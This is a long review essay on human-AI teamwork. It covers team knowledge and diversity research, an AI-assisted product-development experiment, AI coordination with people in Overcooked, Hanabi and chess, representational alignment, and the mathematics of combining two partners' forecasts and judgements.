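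Teams probably need both shared and specialised knowledge, because members can only draw on each other's expertise if they agree on who knows what. If you think I am watching the oxygen level and I think you are, our different skills are no help. *Multiteam Systems in Long Duration Exploration Missions*, an interview study of spaceflight teams, describes a case in which a job went undone because two teams each believed it belonged to the other and politely left it alone. Members of a good team can therefore know very different things about the work, but they need roughly the same understanding of how they have divided it. DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus suggest that specialised knowledge may help a team more when its members also share this understanding, but when they wrote, too few studies had measured both to test the idea properly.

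### Does diversity make teams better?

If different knowledge helps, mixed teams ought to do better than teams of similar people. But people tend to favour those they see as members of their own group, so mixed teams may communicate less, quarrel more and do worse.

Wallrich, Opara and colleagues (2024), in *The Relationship Between Team Diversity and Team Performance*, assembled the largest body of evidence on this so far, with 2,638 correlations from 615 reports in 13 languages. They committed in advance to calling any average correlation below 0.1 insubstantial. All three kinds of diversity came out far below that:

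- demographic diversity, mostly differences in gender and age, at 0.014;
- cognitive diversity, which here means differences in education, personality, values and the like, at 0.020;
- job-related diversity, mostly differences in function (sales or engineering, say) and length of service, at 0.042.

The next table compares these figures with those for team knowledge. The last column gives the chance that a team in the upper half on the first measure is also in the upper half on performance, assuming both follow a bell curve. If the two were unrelated, the chance would be 50%.

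| What researchers measured | Correlation with performance | Chance of above-median performance | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transactive memory | 0.44 | 64.5% | DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus |
| Shared mental models | 0.32 | 60.4% | DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus |
| Job-related diversity | 0.042 | 51.3% | Wallrich and colleagues |
| Cognitive diversity | 0.020 | 50.6% | Wallrich and colleagues |
| Demographic diversity | 0.014 | 50.4% | Wallrich and colleagues |

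Wallrich and colleagues estimate that the true correlation between diversity and performance varies by setting, lying between −0.17 and 0.22 in most, so diversity may help one team and harm another. They had limited success in identifying which teams benefit. The correlation was somewhat stronger for research and development teams (0.058) and for creative results (0.056), but even there diversity accounts for less than half of one per cent of the variation in performance.

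"Cognitive diversity" is also a loose term for what the studies measured. Sixty per cent of the correlations under that heading concern people's level of education or the subject of their degree. A degree is poor evidence of how someone thinks, though an engineer and a historian may approach a problem differently. Differences in personality and intelligence are closer to what the term means, but the evidence on them was inconclusive.

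What each measure counts helps explain the distance between the top and the bottom of the table. A diversity score records only that members differ, while a high score for transactive memory also requires that they know how they differ and use those differences. Many groups never use them. Bienefeld and colleagues (2023) note in *Human-AI teaming* that members tend to discuss what everyone already knows. When one person mentions a familiar fact, the others confirm it, which encourages more of the same, and a fact that only the junior nurse knows may never come up.

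Some evidence suggests that teams work best when their members differ moderately in how they think. *The Impact of Cognitive Style Diversity on Implicit Learning in Teams* (Aggarwal, Woolley and colleagues, 2019) examined cognitive style, meaning whether people tend to think in words, in whole images or in spatial relations between parts. The researchers put 337 people into 98 teams of two to five and gave them up to four hours of varied tasks, including brainstorming, visual puzzles and negotiation. Teams with a moderate mix of styles did best across the tasks. The researchers suggest that very similar teams lacked some useful ways of working, while members of very mixed teams had trouble understanding each other.

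The teams then played a game without talking. In each of ten rounds, every member secretly chose a number from 0 to 40. If everyone chose 40, each earned 4,000 points. Someone who chose 40 while a teammate chose 0 lost 800. Choosing 0 guaranteed 2,400. The best result required each player to trust that all the others would take the same risk. Teams that had done well on the earlier tasks learned to coordinate faster, so Aggarwal and colleagues infer that too wide a mix of styles also slows this learning. In their earlier work, a mix of styles helped members learn who was good at what (transactive memory) but made it harder for them to agree on priorities.

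Claims that moderate diversity is best for team performance deserve some caution. Among the English-language reports that Wallrich and colleagues collected, 33 tested for a curved relationship, but only one properly checked that performance falls again at high diversity. Most of the others used a test that would also give a positive result if the benefits of diversity levelled off.

### Specialists with an AI at Procter & Gamble

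Companies often build teams around differences in expertise. At the consumer goods company Procter & Gamble, new products start with small teams that combine commercial and research and development staff. *The Cybernetic Teammate* (Dell'Acqua et al., 2026) tested what happens to such teams when an AI joins them.

Dell'Acqua and colleagues randomly assigned 791 employees to work alone or in pairs, with or without AI. Between May and July 2024, each employee spent a day developing an idea to meet a real need in their own business unit. Every pair had one commercial and one technical specialist, who met by video call. The AI was a chat tool built on GPT-4, a model well behind today's best, and its users got an hour of training. Experts scored the proposals from 1 to 10 without knowing which group each came from.

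| Who worked on the proposal | Proposals | Quality compared with one person without AI | Share among the top 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person | 154 | – | 5.8% |
| Two people | 115 | +0.24 standard deviations | 9.5% |
| One person with AI | 155 | +0.37 | 7.7% |
| Two people with AI | 126 | +0.39 | 15.0% |

One person with AI did at least as well as two people without it. AI raised the quality of an individual's proposal by about 9.6%, compared with about 6.3% for a human colleague.

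The AI also removed a difference between specialists working alone. Without it, technical staff proposed more technical ideas and commercial staff more commercial ones. With it, the two groups' proposals were about equally technical, and their quality did not fall. When pairs worked without AI, their proposals fell into two clusters, one technical and one commercial, probably because one partner's perspective dominated. With AI, most pairs' proposals were somewhere in between.

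The AI gave specialists working alone some of the knowledge a colleague would have brought. This also made a human colleague less valuable on average. Adding a second person raised quality by 0.24 standard deviations without AI and by only 0.02 with it, although both estimates are rough. Pairs with AI produced the most proposals in the top tenth, but their lead over individuals with AI, 15.0% to 7.7%, falls just short of statistical significance.

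People without AI were better at judging their own ideas. Each person or pair came up with five ideas, then chose one to develop. Pairs without AI picked their best idea about half the time, compared with roughly 37% for those with AI. Dell'Acqua and colleagues suggest that an AI tends to approve of ideas where a colleague would object, or that people know an idea less well when an AI helped write it. AI users still chose better ideas overall, because they had better ideas to choose from.

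The experiment shows augmentation but cannot show synergy, because nobody scored proposals that the AI wrote alone. This gap is serious because more than three quarters of the sentences in many proposals came from the AI. Most of the pairs were also strangers who worked together for a single day, so they had little time to build the transactive memory that makes established teams good. The comparison therefore probably favors the AI.

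### What carries over to an AI partner

The average effects of diversity in human teams are the findings that apply least to teams with an AI. An AI has no age, gender or length of service, and people may not sort it into friendly and rival groups as they do colleagues. The small correlations in human teams therefore don't show that an AI's differences are useless, but they are a reason to doubt that difference automatically helps, whether the partner is a human or an AI.

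Shared mental models should matter most when partners have to act at once without talking, as in the flight simulator. Experiments in which people play cooperative games with AI partners test this more directly. Someone who reads an AI's advice before deciding has time to ask what it meant, so the two can start with quite different understandings of the case. They still need to agree on the question and on who is checking what. A solicitor who thinks the AI verified the citations in a brief, when it only tidied the prose, has the same problem as the two spaceflight teams.

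Teams have to maintain that agreement as the work changes. The management researcher Bei Yan argues, in Neuroscience News' *Alignment is the Secret to Human-AI Teamwork*, that companies make a mistake when they permanently divide tasks between people and AI. A trading program may handle ordinary days well but misread a sudden crash. Yan says people learn when to rely on their own judgement through working with the system for a while, and they adjust their trust as they go.

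Transactive memory is probably the better model for a human-AI pair, but it works in only one direction. Meske, Hermanns and Brachten (2026), in *The GenAI Who Knew Too Little*, interviewed 14 people who regularly used AI for work such as writing, programming and data analysis. These users had learned what the AI was good for, but the AI recognised their expertise only temporarily. By default, a chat assistant starts each new conversation with no information about what its user is good at, so the user has to explain again or give it a description to read. This can make even a knowledgeable assistant hard to work with.

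An AI's broad knowledge creates a different problem. In a couple, "ask her about the boiler" is a good rule because you can choose whom to ask by topic. An AI will answer questions on any topic, including the user's own speciality, so a directory arranged by topic will nearly always point to it. The user needs a finer directory that records which kinds of question the AI tends to get wrong. They will have to build it from experience, since Meske and colleagues conclude that the AI lacks metamemory, a sense of what it does and doesn't know. One of their interviewees complained that AI "always acts as if it knows everything, even when it doesn't".

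We often trust people without checking what they say. Another interviewee described believing a supervisor because the supervisor was so much more knowledgeable. Colleagues have job titles and track records, and one who is often wrong may lose standing or a promotion, whereas an AI has no career to damage. The people Meske and colleagues interviewed trusted AI to polish text whose content they had already checked, but verified any facts it supplied. This is sensible, although it uses up some of the time that dividing the work was supposed to save. Fourteen interviews can't show how common the habit is.

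The AI systems in these interviews mostly waited for instructions. In a good human team, someone with relevant knowledge speaks up before anyone asks, so the group hears about facts that only one member knows. An AI can help some teams do this. Bienefeld and colleagues studied intensive-care teams that had access to a diagnostic AI. According to *When Does GenAI Use Support Critical Thinking* (2026), teams that used it as a source of knowledge came up with more new hypotheses and spoke up more, but only if they were already among the better teams.

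An AI partner can also affect what people know about each other. Gonzalez and colleagues think it could help, because an AI with lasting access to a team's records could track who knows what and direct people to the right colleague. But it could also do harm. According to *When AI Joins the Team!* (2026), software developers stay up to date on each other's expertise by asking each other questions. The paper predicts that any effect of AI on a team's shared knowledge will depend on how often they still do this. A developer who asks the AI about the payment code may get a good answer faster, but they won't find out that the colleague at the next desk wrote it, or that she plans to replace it next month.

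## Understanding a partner without resembling it

Shared mental models probably help human teams because they let members predict each other. But people can also learn a partner's habits by watching, as a goalkeeper learns where a striker likes to shoot. If watching works as well as sharing a mental model, coordination requires an accurate model of the partner, and thinking like the partner is only one way to get it.

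Researchers can test this with games by comparing how well three AIs do with the same partner. One plays like a person, another plays differently but predicts what a person will do, and the third has no information about people.

### Practising with copies

Many of the strongest game-playing AIs, including programs that beat the best humans at Go, learned by playing huge numbers of games with copies of themselves. This method, called self-play, works less well for cooperation. Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) use two small examples to explain why in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*.

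In their competitive example, an AI that expects perfect play picks the option that should bring it 3 points, and it gets 7 if its opponent blunders. In the cooperative example, both players get the same reward, so the AI picks the option that could bring 8 points and relies on its partner to choose well. If the partner chooses badly, both get 1 point, the worst result available, so the AI has to allow for a partner's mistakes even though it could safely ignore an opponent's.

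Partners with different conventions can fail to coordinate even when neither makes a mistake. Driving on the left is as safe as driving on the right, provided everyone does the same. Copies of an AI that train together settle on one such convention, more or less by chance, and never meet a partner who uses a different one. In the card game Hanabi, agents learned to use the hint "red" or "yellow" to mean that the partner's newest card was playable, which no human partner would guess.

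Other AIs can't guess an agent's private signalling conventions either. When *The Hanabi Challenge* (2019) paired learning agents from separate training runs, they scored close to zero out of 25. The agents had the same goal and had learned from the same rules, but each had developed its own conventions.

### A shared kitchen

Carroll and colleagues built a simplified version of the video game Overcooked to find out whether a model of people would help. Two cooks put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, put it in a dish and serve it for 20 points. The game had five kitchens, including a cramped room where the cooks easily collide and one where neither can serve a soup alone.

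The researchers recorded about 16 games between people in each kitchen and trained a program to imitate the players. They then compared agents trained by self-play, an agent trained with the imitator, and the imitator itself. Each played with a second imitator, trained on separate games, which stood in for a person.

The self-play agents did very well with their own copies, but with the stand-in they struggled to match even the simple imitator. The agent that had practised with the imitator did best. So the imitator, which played most like a person, was a worse partner than an agent that had learned what people tend to do and worked out its own response.

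Sixty people then played all five kitchens, each person paired with one kind of agent. The imitator was not in this test. The agent with the human model scored significantly higher than two kinds of self-play agent. It outscored both in three kitchens and roughly tied with the better one in the other two. In some cases, it and its human partner outscored pairs of people.

Its lead was smaller with people than with the stand-in, perhaps because they learned to work around the self-play agents' habits. Carroll and colleagues excluded games in which participants mostly watched the AI or got in its way. With those games included, the lead over ordinary self-play was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.06).

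The self-play agents did not adapt to their human partners. In one kitchen they used only the top pot, and waited for the human to serve soup from it while the human was filling the bottom one. In a ring-shaped kitchen they would only go round in one direction, and kept bumping into people until the people gave way. The agent with the human model could lead or follow.

A slightly wrong partner model can be worse than none. Carroll and colleagues also tried agents that planned each move by calculating what the partner would do next. These did well with an exact model of the stand-in, but when they used the other imitator as their model, they often got stuck in loops and earned little or nothing. Models of people are never exact, and *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) found that imitators of this kind don't cover the full range of ways people play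 Overcooked.

### Why Hanabi players preferred the weaker-looking design

In Hanabi, two players build five piles of cards in order, one for each colour, and can score at most 25 points. Each player sees the partner's cards but not their own, and the team has a limited supply of hints about colours and numbers. To play well, you have to work out why your partner gave you one hint rather than another.

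After the early failures, researchers tried to keep agents from inventing private codes. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) introduced the Other-Play method, which trains an agent to do well even if its partner has relabelled things the rules treat as interchangeable, such as colours. A code like "red means play your newest card" is then useless, because the partner might have swapped red with blue.

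The scores below come from the survey of earlier work in *Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi* (Siu, Peña and colleagues, 2021). Test conditions varied, so small differences mean little.

| Learned agent | With a copy of itself | With separately trained agents | With people |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACHA | 22.7 | 1.0 | – |
| SAD | 24.0 | 3.0 | – |
| SAD, also trained to predict which cards are playable | 24.0 | 21.1 | 9.2 |
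| Other-Play | 24.1 | 22.5 | 15.8 |

Playing well with other AIs did not guarantee playing well with people. The third agent lost only 3 points with unfamiliar AIs, but 15 with humans. Other-Play scored 15.8 with people, though only a few had tried it. That was about as good as the best programs that follow hand-written rules, which scored about 15 with people. Pairs of people on one Hanabi website averaged 17, according to *Reinforcement Learning on Human Decision Models for Uniquely Collaborative AI Teammates* (2021).

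Siu and colleagues then had 29 people play three games with Other-Play and three with SmartBot, a program whose hand-written rules include common human conventions. The players weren't told which partner they had. Their scores with the two partners did not differ significantly, but they clearly preferred SmartBot. They trusted it more, understood it better and even thought it was the better player.

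Experienced players disliked Other-Play most. One of them scored 70 points over three games with Other-Play and 35 with SmartBot, but still gave SmartBot the strongest possible preference. Another participant gave up on Other-Play after it ignored several hints, complaining, "I gave him information and he just throws it away".

A larger experiment makes it less likely that people want a partner who thinks as they do, which this result seemed to suggest because SmartBot used their conventions. *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* (Siu, Peña and colleagues, 2025) reports how 241 people rated eight kinds of agent, with each person playing with two. Agents that used "off-belief learning" received some of the highest ratings. The simplest of these act on what a hint literally shows and ignore what a partner might have meant by it. More advanced versions assume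 that the partner plays like a simpler version. None of them learned human conventions, but people could follow what they were doing.

SmartBot and Other-Play got about the same ratings this time, so the clear preference found in 2021 may have depended on that year's small, mostly experienced group of players. The team's score was again a poor guide to people's ratings, with a correlation of only 0.20 when the researchers left out an agent that played at random.

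People did mind moves that looked senseless. Participants could press a button when a move seemed questionable, and 43% of the presses made after the AI played a card were about a card that the AI had enough information to identify as unplayable. Avoiding such moves probably makes a partner easier to accept, and the partners need to resemble each other only in what they count as an obvious blunder.

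### Unfamiliar partners in 2025 and 2026

Carroll and colleagues suspected that self-play would work better if a single agent had to learn many kitchens, since it couldn't rely on a routine for one of them. In 2025, Jha and colleagues tried this and found that the agent coordinated better with new human partners, although it had trained only with itself.

Training agents in varied kitchens doesn't remove private habits altogether. Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, trained several agents this way and found that some went clockwise and others anticlockwise from the same spot. They therefore added a second stage, in which a new agent practised in many kitchens with many partners, including beginner versions from early in training. At each step, the new agent had to predict what the kitchen would look like next,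 which depends partly on what the partner is about to do.

Seventy-three people played with this agent and five other agents in two kitchens. It scored highest, although it had never encountered either kitchen and four of the others had trained in them. People also found it the most adaptable and the least frustrating.

This agent learned nothing from human games, but it still formed a model of its partner. It predicted people's movements better than chance, and its estimate of their skill loosely matched how much Overcooked experience they reported. It also used such estimates to decide where to put its onion. With a skilled AI partner, it used the nearest pot and left the partner to fill the other. With a weaker one, it walked to the pot that needed only one more onion, so that at least one soup would get made. The model was crude because it captured a partner's general skill level but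 not their particular intentions.

AI agents still tend to work less well with people than with other AIs. In *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026), practice with a varied set of imperfect partners helped an agent work with 40 human players, but scores with people were still generally lower than scores between AIs. Researchers rank most new agents by how well they perform with artificial partners. *Cognitively Constrained Partners for Zero-Shot Coordination in Real-Time Partitioned Control* (2026) points out that researchers rarely check whether the ranking holds with people.

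Language models learn from human writing and so pick up human conventions, which might give them an advantage. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues, 2026) tested how they coordinate with each other. In one of the games, Alice sees a cat or a dog and Bob tries to guess which it is. The pair gains 10 points if he is right and loses 10 if he is wrong. Alice can remove a wall so that Bob sees the animal, which loses the pair 5 points, or signal without losing any points by turning a light on or leaving it off. She can also end the game, which earns 1 point, and Bob can decline to guess, which earns half a point.

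The light is worth using only if Alice and Bob agree on what it means. If the chance that they do is *p* and Bob always guesses, signalling earns an average of 10*p* − 10(1 − *p*), or 20*p* − 10. Removing the wall always earns 5. Alice should therefore use the light only if she is more than 75% sure that Bob reads it as she does, and the game gives her no basis for that confidence. Gemini 3 Pro treated "on" as the natural signal for cat, while GPT-5.2 treated it as the natural signal for dog.

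Telling a model that its partner was an identical copy made it play worse. GPT-5.2 had removed the wall in about 75% of games, but did so in only about 5% once it was told that it was playing with itself. In the rest, it turned the light on whichever animal it saw, which gave its partner no information. The model overestimated how much a similar partner would understand without being told.

Most of these models date from around the end of 2025, and results from newer ones are mixed. More reasoning led Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 to remove the wall more often, but GPT-5.6 Sol did so far less often than GPT-5.2. A short instruction to avoid arbitrary conventions fixed the problem in this game. In another game, where players had to use the meaning of hints, language models did as well as people and used the same strategies. Human-like habits seem to help when words already have a shared meaning.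 When they don't, it is safer for a model to detect that it can't predict its partner.

### Chess with a weaker partner

Skill, resemblance and understanding are easiest to tell apart in chess, because researchers have programs that are strong in each. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (2020) introduced Maia, a program that learns from online games to choose the moves that human players of a given rating would make, including their mistakes. Leela, an open-source version of the champion program AlphaZero, plays far better than any human.

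Hamade, McIlroy-Young and colleagues (2024), in *Designing Skill-Compatible AI*, asked what kind of program makes a good partner for a weak player. Their weak player was a version of Maia that imitates people near the bottom fifth of an online chess site. It played in two team formats:

- In "tag team", a coin toss before every move decides which partner makes it, and the partners can't consult.
- In "hand and brain", the stronger partner names a type of piece, such as a knight, and the weaker one chooses which knight to move and where.

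People play hand and brain too. The grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura has said that when he plays as the brain, he often picks a worse move because it suits his partner better.

Hamade and colleagues built three programs to do something similar. Expector has models of the other players. In tag team, it looks two moves ahead, allows for each possible result of the coin tosses, and picks the move with the best average chance of winning. Attuned is a copy of Leela with extra training on games in these formats. Tree looks ahead using only Maia's evaluations of moves and positions, so it is like a version of the weak player that looks further ahead. Each program played with Maia against a team of Leela and an identical Maia.

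The table gives the percentage of points each program won, with a draw counting as half a win. A score of 50 would mean the teams were equally good. The last column shows how the tag-team version did in an ordinary game against Leela, without partners.

| Stronger partner | Tag team | Hand and brain | Alone against Leela |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expector | 66.5 | 56.5 | 14.0 |
| Tree | 56.5 | 60.0 | 0.5 |
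| Attuned | 55.0 | 55.0 | 12.5 |
| A second Maia | 7.5 | 27.5 | 0.0 |

All three programs were much weaker than Leela but still beat it when each side had a weak partner. The last row matters most for the claim about similar minds, because two Maias resemble each other more than any other pair in the experiment, and they did by far the worst.

In tag team, Expector won by trading slightly weaker moves of its own for better moves from its partner. Its own moves lowered its team's winning chances by an average of 1.37 percentage points, compared with 1.16 for Leela's, a difference of 0.21. Its partner's moves lowered them by an average of 3.37 points, compared with 4.21 for the Maia on Leela's team, a difference of 0.84.

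Expector's 66.5% in the table came partly from setting traps for the opposing team's weak player, so it overstates how much understanding a partner contributed. A version that tried only to help its partner scored 57%, which was still enough to win, and one that tried only to trick the opponent scored 62.5%.

Some resemblance may also help. In hand and brain, Tree would have chosen the same move as its partner 60% of the time, compared with 44% for Leela, and Tree did best in that format. But full agreement hurt performance. When the researchers let Maia choose every move without a brain, its score fell to 40%. The brain sometimes forced Maia to play worse moves, but its corrections helped more than those moves hurt.

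Expector's predictions also worked only for certain kinds of partner. The researchers replaced Maia with a weakened version of the chess engine Stockfish that was about as strong as Maia but played in a very different style. Expector still predicted Maia's moves, and its score dropped to 44%. It did better with models of 23 individual human players, scoring significantly above 50% with 18 of them, though its median score was only 53.3%. A rough idea of how people play therefore seems to be enough for working with many of them.

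No humans played in these matches. A person might learn from a strong partner during the game or become annoyed by its strange moves, as the Hanabi players did.

### Seeing the same things as similar

Partners who act differently may still need to understand their task in similar terms. Representational alignment is the degree to which two systems represent the same things in similar ways. *Alignment with human representations supports robust few-shot learning* (Sucholutsky and Griffiths, 2023) gives the example of an alchemist and a chemist, who find it hard to learn from each other because their ideas of what substances are differ so much.

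One common measure, representational similarity analysis, compares judgements of similarity. Suppose that a child and a biologist rate how alike three animals are, from 0 to 1:

| Pair | Child | Biologist |
|---|---|---|
| whale and shark | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| whale and cow | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| shark and cow | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The correlation between the two columns is about −0.13, so the two people show almost no alignment, although both can name every animal. For an AI, researchers calculate the similarities from the numbers that represent each picture or word inside the network. The method compares only the pattern of similarities, so the two systems don't need to have anything in common on the inside.

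High alignment between partners doesn't show that either is right. *The Curious Case of Representational Alignment* (2024) studies artificial agents that invent a language for describing pictures. It measures how well the agents align with the pictures as well as with each other, because two agents might agree perfectly about something that isn't a feature of the picture.

Sucholutsky and Griffiths tested whether alignment with people helps a model learn a new category from a few examples. They found a U-shaped relationship, in which models with high or low alignment learned well and those in between did worst. This helps explain why earlier studies had not consistently found a benefit from alignment. If some of them had compared low with medium alignment, more alignment would have looked harmful.

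A rough analogy shows how the middle could be worst. If a friend who gives you directions is always right, you can follow her, and if she always confuses left and right, you can do the opposite. If she is wrong half the time, her directions don't help you. The analogy shows only that a U-shape is possible, and a model with low alignment may instead have found another good way of sorting things.

Teachers also give pupils a few well-chosen examples, so alignment could matter for teaching. If a teacher and pupil see the same things as similar, the pupil is more likely to generalise from an example as the teacher intends. But a teacher can also allow for differences in how the pupil sees things. In the assistance games described earlier, the human taught best by choosing actions based on what the robot would infer from them. The U-shaped result is about how well models learn on their own, so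 it can't show whether alignment or allowing for differences works better between a person and an AI.

Similar representations don't ensure similar behaviour, either. In *Getting aligned on representational alignment*, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023) note that systems can give the same outputs from different representations, and different outputs from the same ones. They still think representational alignment is worth studying, because a system's initial representations limit what it will learn to do. *Toward Complementary Intelligence* lists it among the ways to build AI that complements people. Alignment is compatible with complementary strengths because partners can share concepts and still make different mistakes.

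### Thinking with people

Some researchers want AI to be a partner in reasoning. *Building Machines that Learn and Think with People* (Collins et al., 2024) sets three conditions for a good "thought partner": it can understand us, we can understand it, and it understands the world well enough for us to have common ground. An older ambition was to build machines that think *like* people, and the title changes "like" to "with".

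A thought partner can meet the condition of understanding us without resembling us, as long as it has a good partner model. Expector had one while playing much better chess than Maia. Collins and colleagues want to use findings from cognitive science about human thinking, so a thought partner might well contain a component that thinks as we do, just as Expector contains a copy of Maia. But it would use that component to predict us, and could reach its own conclusions in some other way.

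It is harder to say what would make an AI easy for us to understand. Resemblance helps, since people often predict a partner by asking what they would do themselves. The off-belief agents show that, at least in Hanabi, a partner can also be easy to follow because its actions make sense without any hidden code. An AI that gives medical or legal advice has far more to explain than a card player, and people may need it to put its reasons in terms they already use.

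Common ground requires partners to have concepts that let them refer to the same things, and a few agreed facts to start from. They must think alike in this limited sense, but one can still know much more than the other, and they can weigh the evidence differently and make different mistakes.

The three conditions are also not enough to make a partner useful. Two copies of Maia share all their concepts and understand each other about as well as any partners could, but when one blunders, the other has probably overlooked the same thing.

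## When different mistakes make a pair more accurate

How much a pair can gain when its members make different mistakes depends on the task. When the answer is a number, such as next month's sales, the pair can average two estimates so that opposite errors cancel. On a yes-or-no question, members who disagree have to choose one of the two answers, so different mistakes help only if someone can tell which answer is right.

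### Averaging two estimates

Suppose a manager and an AI both forecast a company's sales, and neither is too high or too low on average. Let s and t be the standard deviations of the manager's and the AI's errors, which measure the errors' typical size. Their squares, the variances, are the average squared errors. The error correlation r is 1 if the two forecasts always miss in the same direction and in proportion, 0 if their misses are unrelated, and negative if one tends to be too high when the other is too low.

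If the pair gives the manager's forecast a weight w and the AI's forecast the remaining 1 − w, the variance of the combined forecast is

w²s² + (1 − w)²t² + 2w(1 − w)rst

The first two terms come from each partner's own errors and the third from their tendency to err together. A little calculus, which the university course notes *Combination of Forecasts* go through step by step, gives the weight that makes the total smallest:

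w = (t² − rst) / (s² + t² − 2rst)

With that weight, the variance is

s²t²(1 − r²) / (s² + t² − 2rst)

The review *Forecast combinations* (2022) credits these weights to a 1969 paper by Bates and Granger. If the partners are equally accurate, the best weight for each is one half, and the variance of the combined error is s²(1 + r)/2. That is half of one partner's variance if their errors are uncorrelated, and three quarters if the correlation is 0.5.

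Partners are rarely equally accurate. In the next table, the manager's typical error is 2 and the AI's is 1, so their variances when they work alone are 4 and 1.

| Error correlation | Best weight for the manager | Variance with the best weight | Variance of a plain average |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.29 | 0.43 | 0.75 |
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 1.25 |
| 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.94 | 1.50 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.75 |
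| 0.8 | −0.33 | 0.80 | 2.05 |

A manager whose errors are twice as large as the AI's can still improve the forecast if those errors differ enough from the AI's. With the best weighting of the two forecasts, the improvement is small when the correlation between their errors is 0.25, and there is none at 0.5. A plain average does worse than the AI alone unless the correlation is below −0.25. When two partners' errors are unrelated, a plain average beats the better partner only if the other partner's errors are less than about 1.73 times as large.

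In the last row, more correlation surprisingly helps again. If the manager forecasts 110 and the AI 104, both are probably too high, and the manager by more. The best forecast is then 102, which is further from the manager's forecast than the AI's is. *The forecast combination puzzle*, by Claeskens, Magnus and colleagues, shows that the best weight falls outside the range from 0 to 1 once the correlation exceeds the ratio of the smaller error to the larger, which is one half here. To use this, the pair has to know the correlation quite well, and few people would think of moving away from a colleague's opinion because the colleague errs in the same direction as the AI.

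Small gains are also easy to lose. At a correlation of 0.25, the manager should get 12.5% of the weight. If the pair gives the manager 25%, the variance goes back up to 1, the same as using the AI's forecast alone. Forecasters have to estimate the best weight from past errors, and as Claeskens and colleagues show, the uncertainty in that estimate adds to the variance of the combined forecast. This is why weights estimated to be optimal often do worse than a plain average, which needs no estimating. The problem is worst when the partners are highly correlated. According to *Downside-Controlled Online Forecast Combination under Delayed and Revised Outcomes* (2026), the variance of the estimated weight grows in proportion to 1/(1 − r²), so it is about five times as large at a correlation of 0.9 as at 0.

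*Forecast combinations* reports that forecasters have often done better by ignoring correlations, because correlations are so hard to estimate. In the example, ignoring the correlation would mean always giving the manager a weight of 0.2. The variance would be 0.96 at a correlation of 0.25, slightly better than the AI alone, but 1.12 at a correlation of 0.5, which is worse. So treating overlapping opinions as independent, known as correlation neglect, does little harm until the overlap is large.

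### Choosing between two answers

Suppose a person and an AI judge the same 100 yes-or-no cases, each is right in 80, and their errors are independent. Both are right in 64 cases, both are wrong in 4, and exactly one is right in the other 32. If the pair keeps the answers they agree on and settles each disagreement correctly with probability p, it gets 64 + 32p cases right on average. Settling disagreements by coin toss gives 80, no better than either partner alone, while always recognising who is right gives 96.

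The next table varies how many of the 20 errors the two partners share.

| Shared errors | Disagreements | Cases right | If p is 40% | If p is 50% | If p is 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 60 + 40p | 76 | 80 | 96 |
| 4 (independent) | 32 | 64 + 32p | 76.8 | 80 | 92.8 |
| 15 | 10 | 75 + 10p | 79 | 80 | 84 |

The less two partners' mistakes overlap, the more cases the pair could get right, but how many it does get right depends on recognising which partner is correct when they disagree. Partners who disagree more often also have more chances to abandon a right answer, so choosing badly does more harm. If each partner alone gets 80 of 100 cases right, a pair that shares 15 errors but settles 90% of its disagreements correctly gets 84 right, slightly more than a pair with independent errors that settles 60% correctly.

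When one partner is more accurate, the pair has to resolve a larger share of its disagreements correctly to beat that partner. Suppose the AI is right in 90 of the 100 cases and the person in 80, again with independent errors. Both are right in 72 cases, only the AI in 18 and only the person in 8. If the pair resolves a share p of the 26 disagreements correctly, it gets 72 + 26p cases right, so to beat the AI, p must exceed 18/26, or about 69%. Someone who always sides with the AI gets exactly that share right. To do better, a person has to overrule the AI sometimes and be right more often than wrong when they do.

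The clinicians in the melanoma study described earlier fell well short of this. They disagreed with the program 505 times, and the final diagnosis was right in 281 of those cases (56%), while the program had been right in 71%.

A pair that only chooses between its partners' answers can't correct the cases both get wrong. Ferrario (2026), in *Tree-Based Formalization of Multi-Agent Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, therefore proposes a stricter test than synergy, in which the pair has to beat someone who always picks the better of the two answers. A pair that scores 96 in the first example has plenty of synergy but fails this test, because it has only matched that perfect chooser. A pair can pass by averaging numerical estimates. If the person's estimate is 12, the AI's is 7 and the truth is 10, the average of 9.5 is closer than either.

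Combining two partners' probabilities can also give a result outside the range of their estimates. Suppose that melanoma and a harmless mole are equally likely to begin with, and that a doctor and a program each put the chance of melanoma at 70% based on independent evidence. Together, their evidence makes it about 84%. Ferrario proves that a rule for combining probabilities can't pass the strict test if its result always lies between the two inputs. But if the doctor and the program had both relied on the same uneven border, the chance would still be 70%, and a doctor who raised it to 84% would be overconfident.

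The best-known argument for difference is the "diversity trumps ability" theorem, which Lu Hong and Scott Page published in 2004. In their model, problem-solvers take turns improving a solution until nobody can improve it further. Under certain assumptions, a large enough group picked at random does better than a group of the best individual solvers. The mathematician Abigail Thompson objected in 2014 that this result comes almost entirely from the assumptions. Hong and Page assume that for every solution short of the best, someone in the pool can improve it. Their group of top performers consists of copies of a single solver who sometimes gets stuck, so it is unsurprising that a group containing everyone who could help does better.

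The theorem offers little support for pairs, since a pair is much smaller than a group of that size. It also assumes that every solver recognises a better solution on seeing it, which would make p 100% in the examples above.

### How weak a partner can be and still help

*Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2022) measured how much people's mistakes differ from those of machines. In the study, 145 people and five image-recognition programs sorted distorted photographs into 16 categories, such as bear, oven and bicycle. The people also rated their confidence as low, medium or high. A statistical model then combined the answers of two people, two programs, or one of each.

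After allowing for which category was right, the underlying confidence scores that the model infers had a correlation of about 0.4 between a person and a program, about 0.7 between two people, and between 0.65 and 0.75 for two programs. Some photographs that fooled almost all the programs were easy for all six people who saw them, and others fooled people but not programs.

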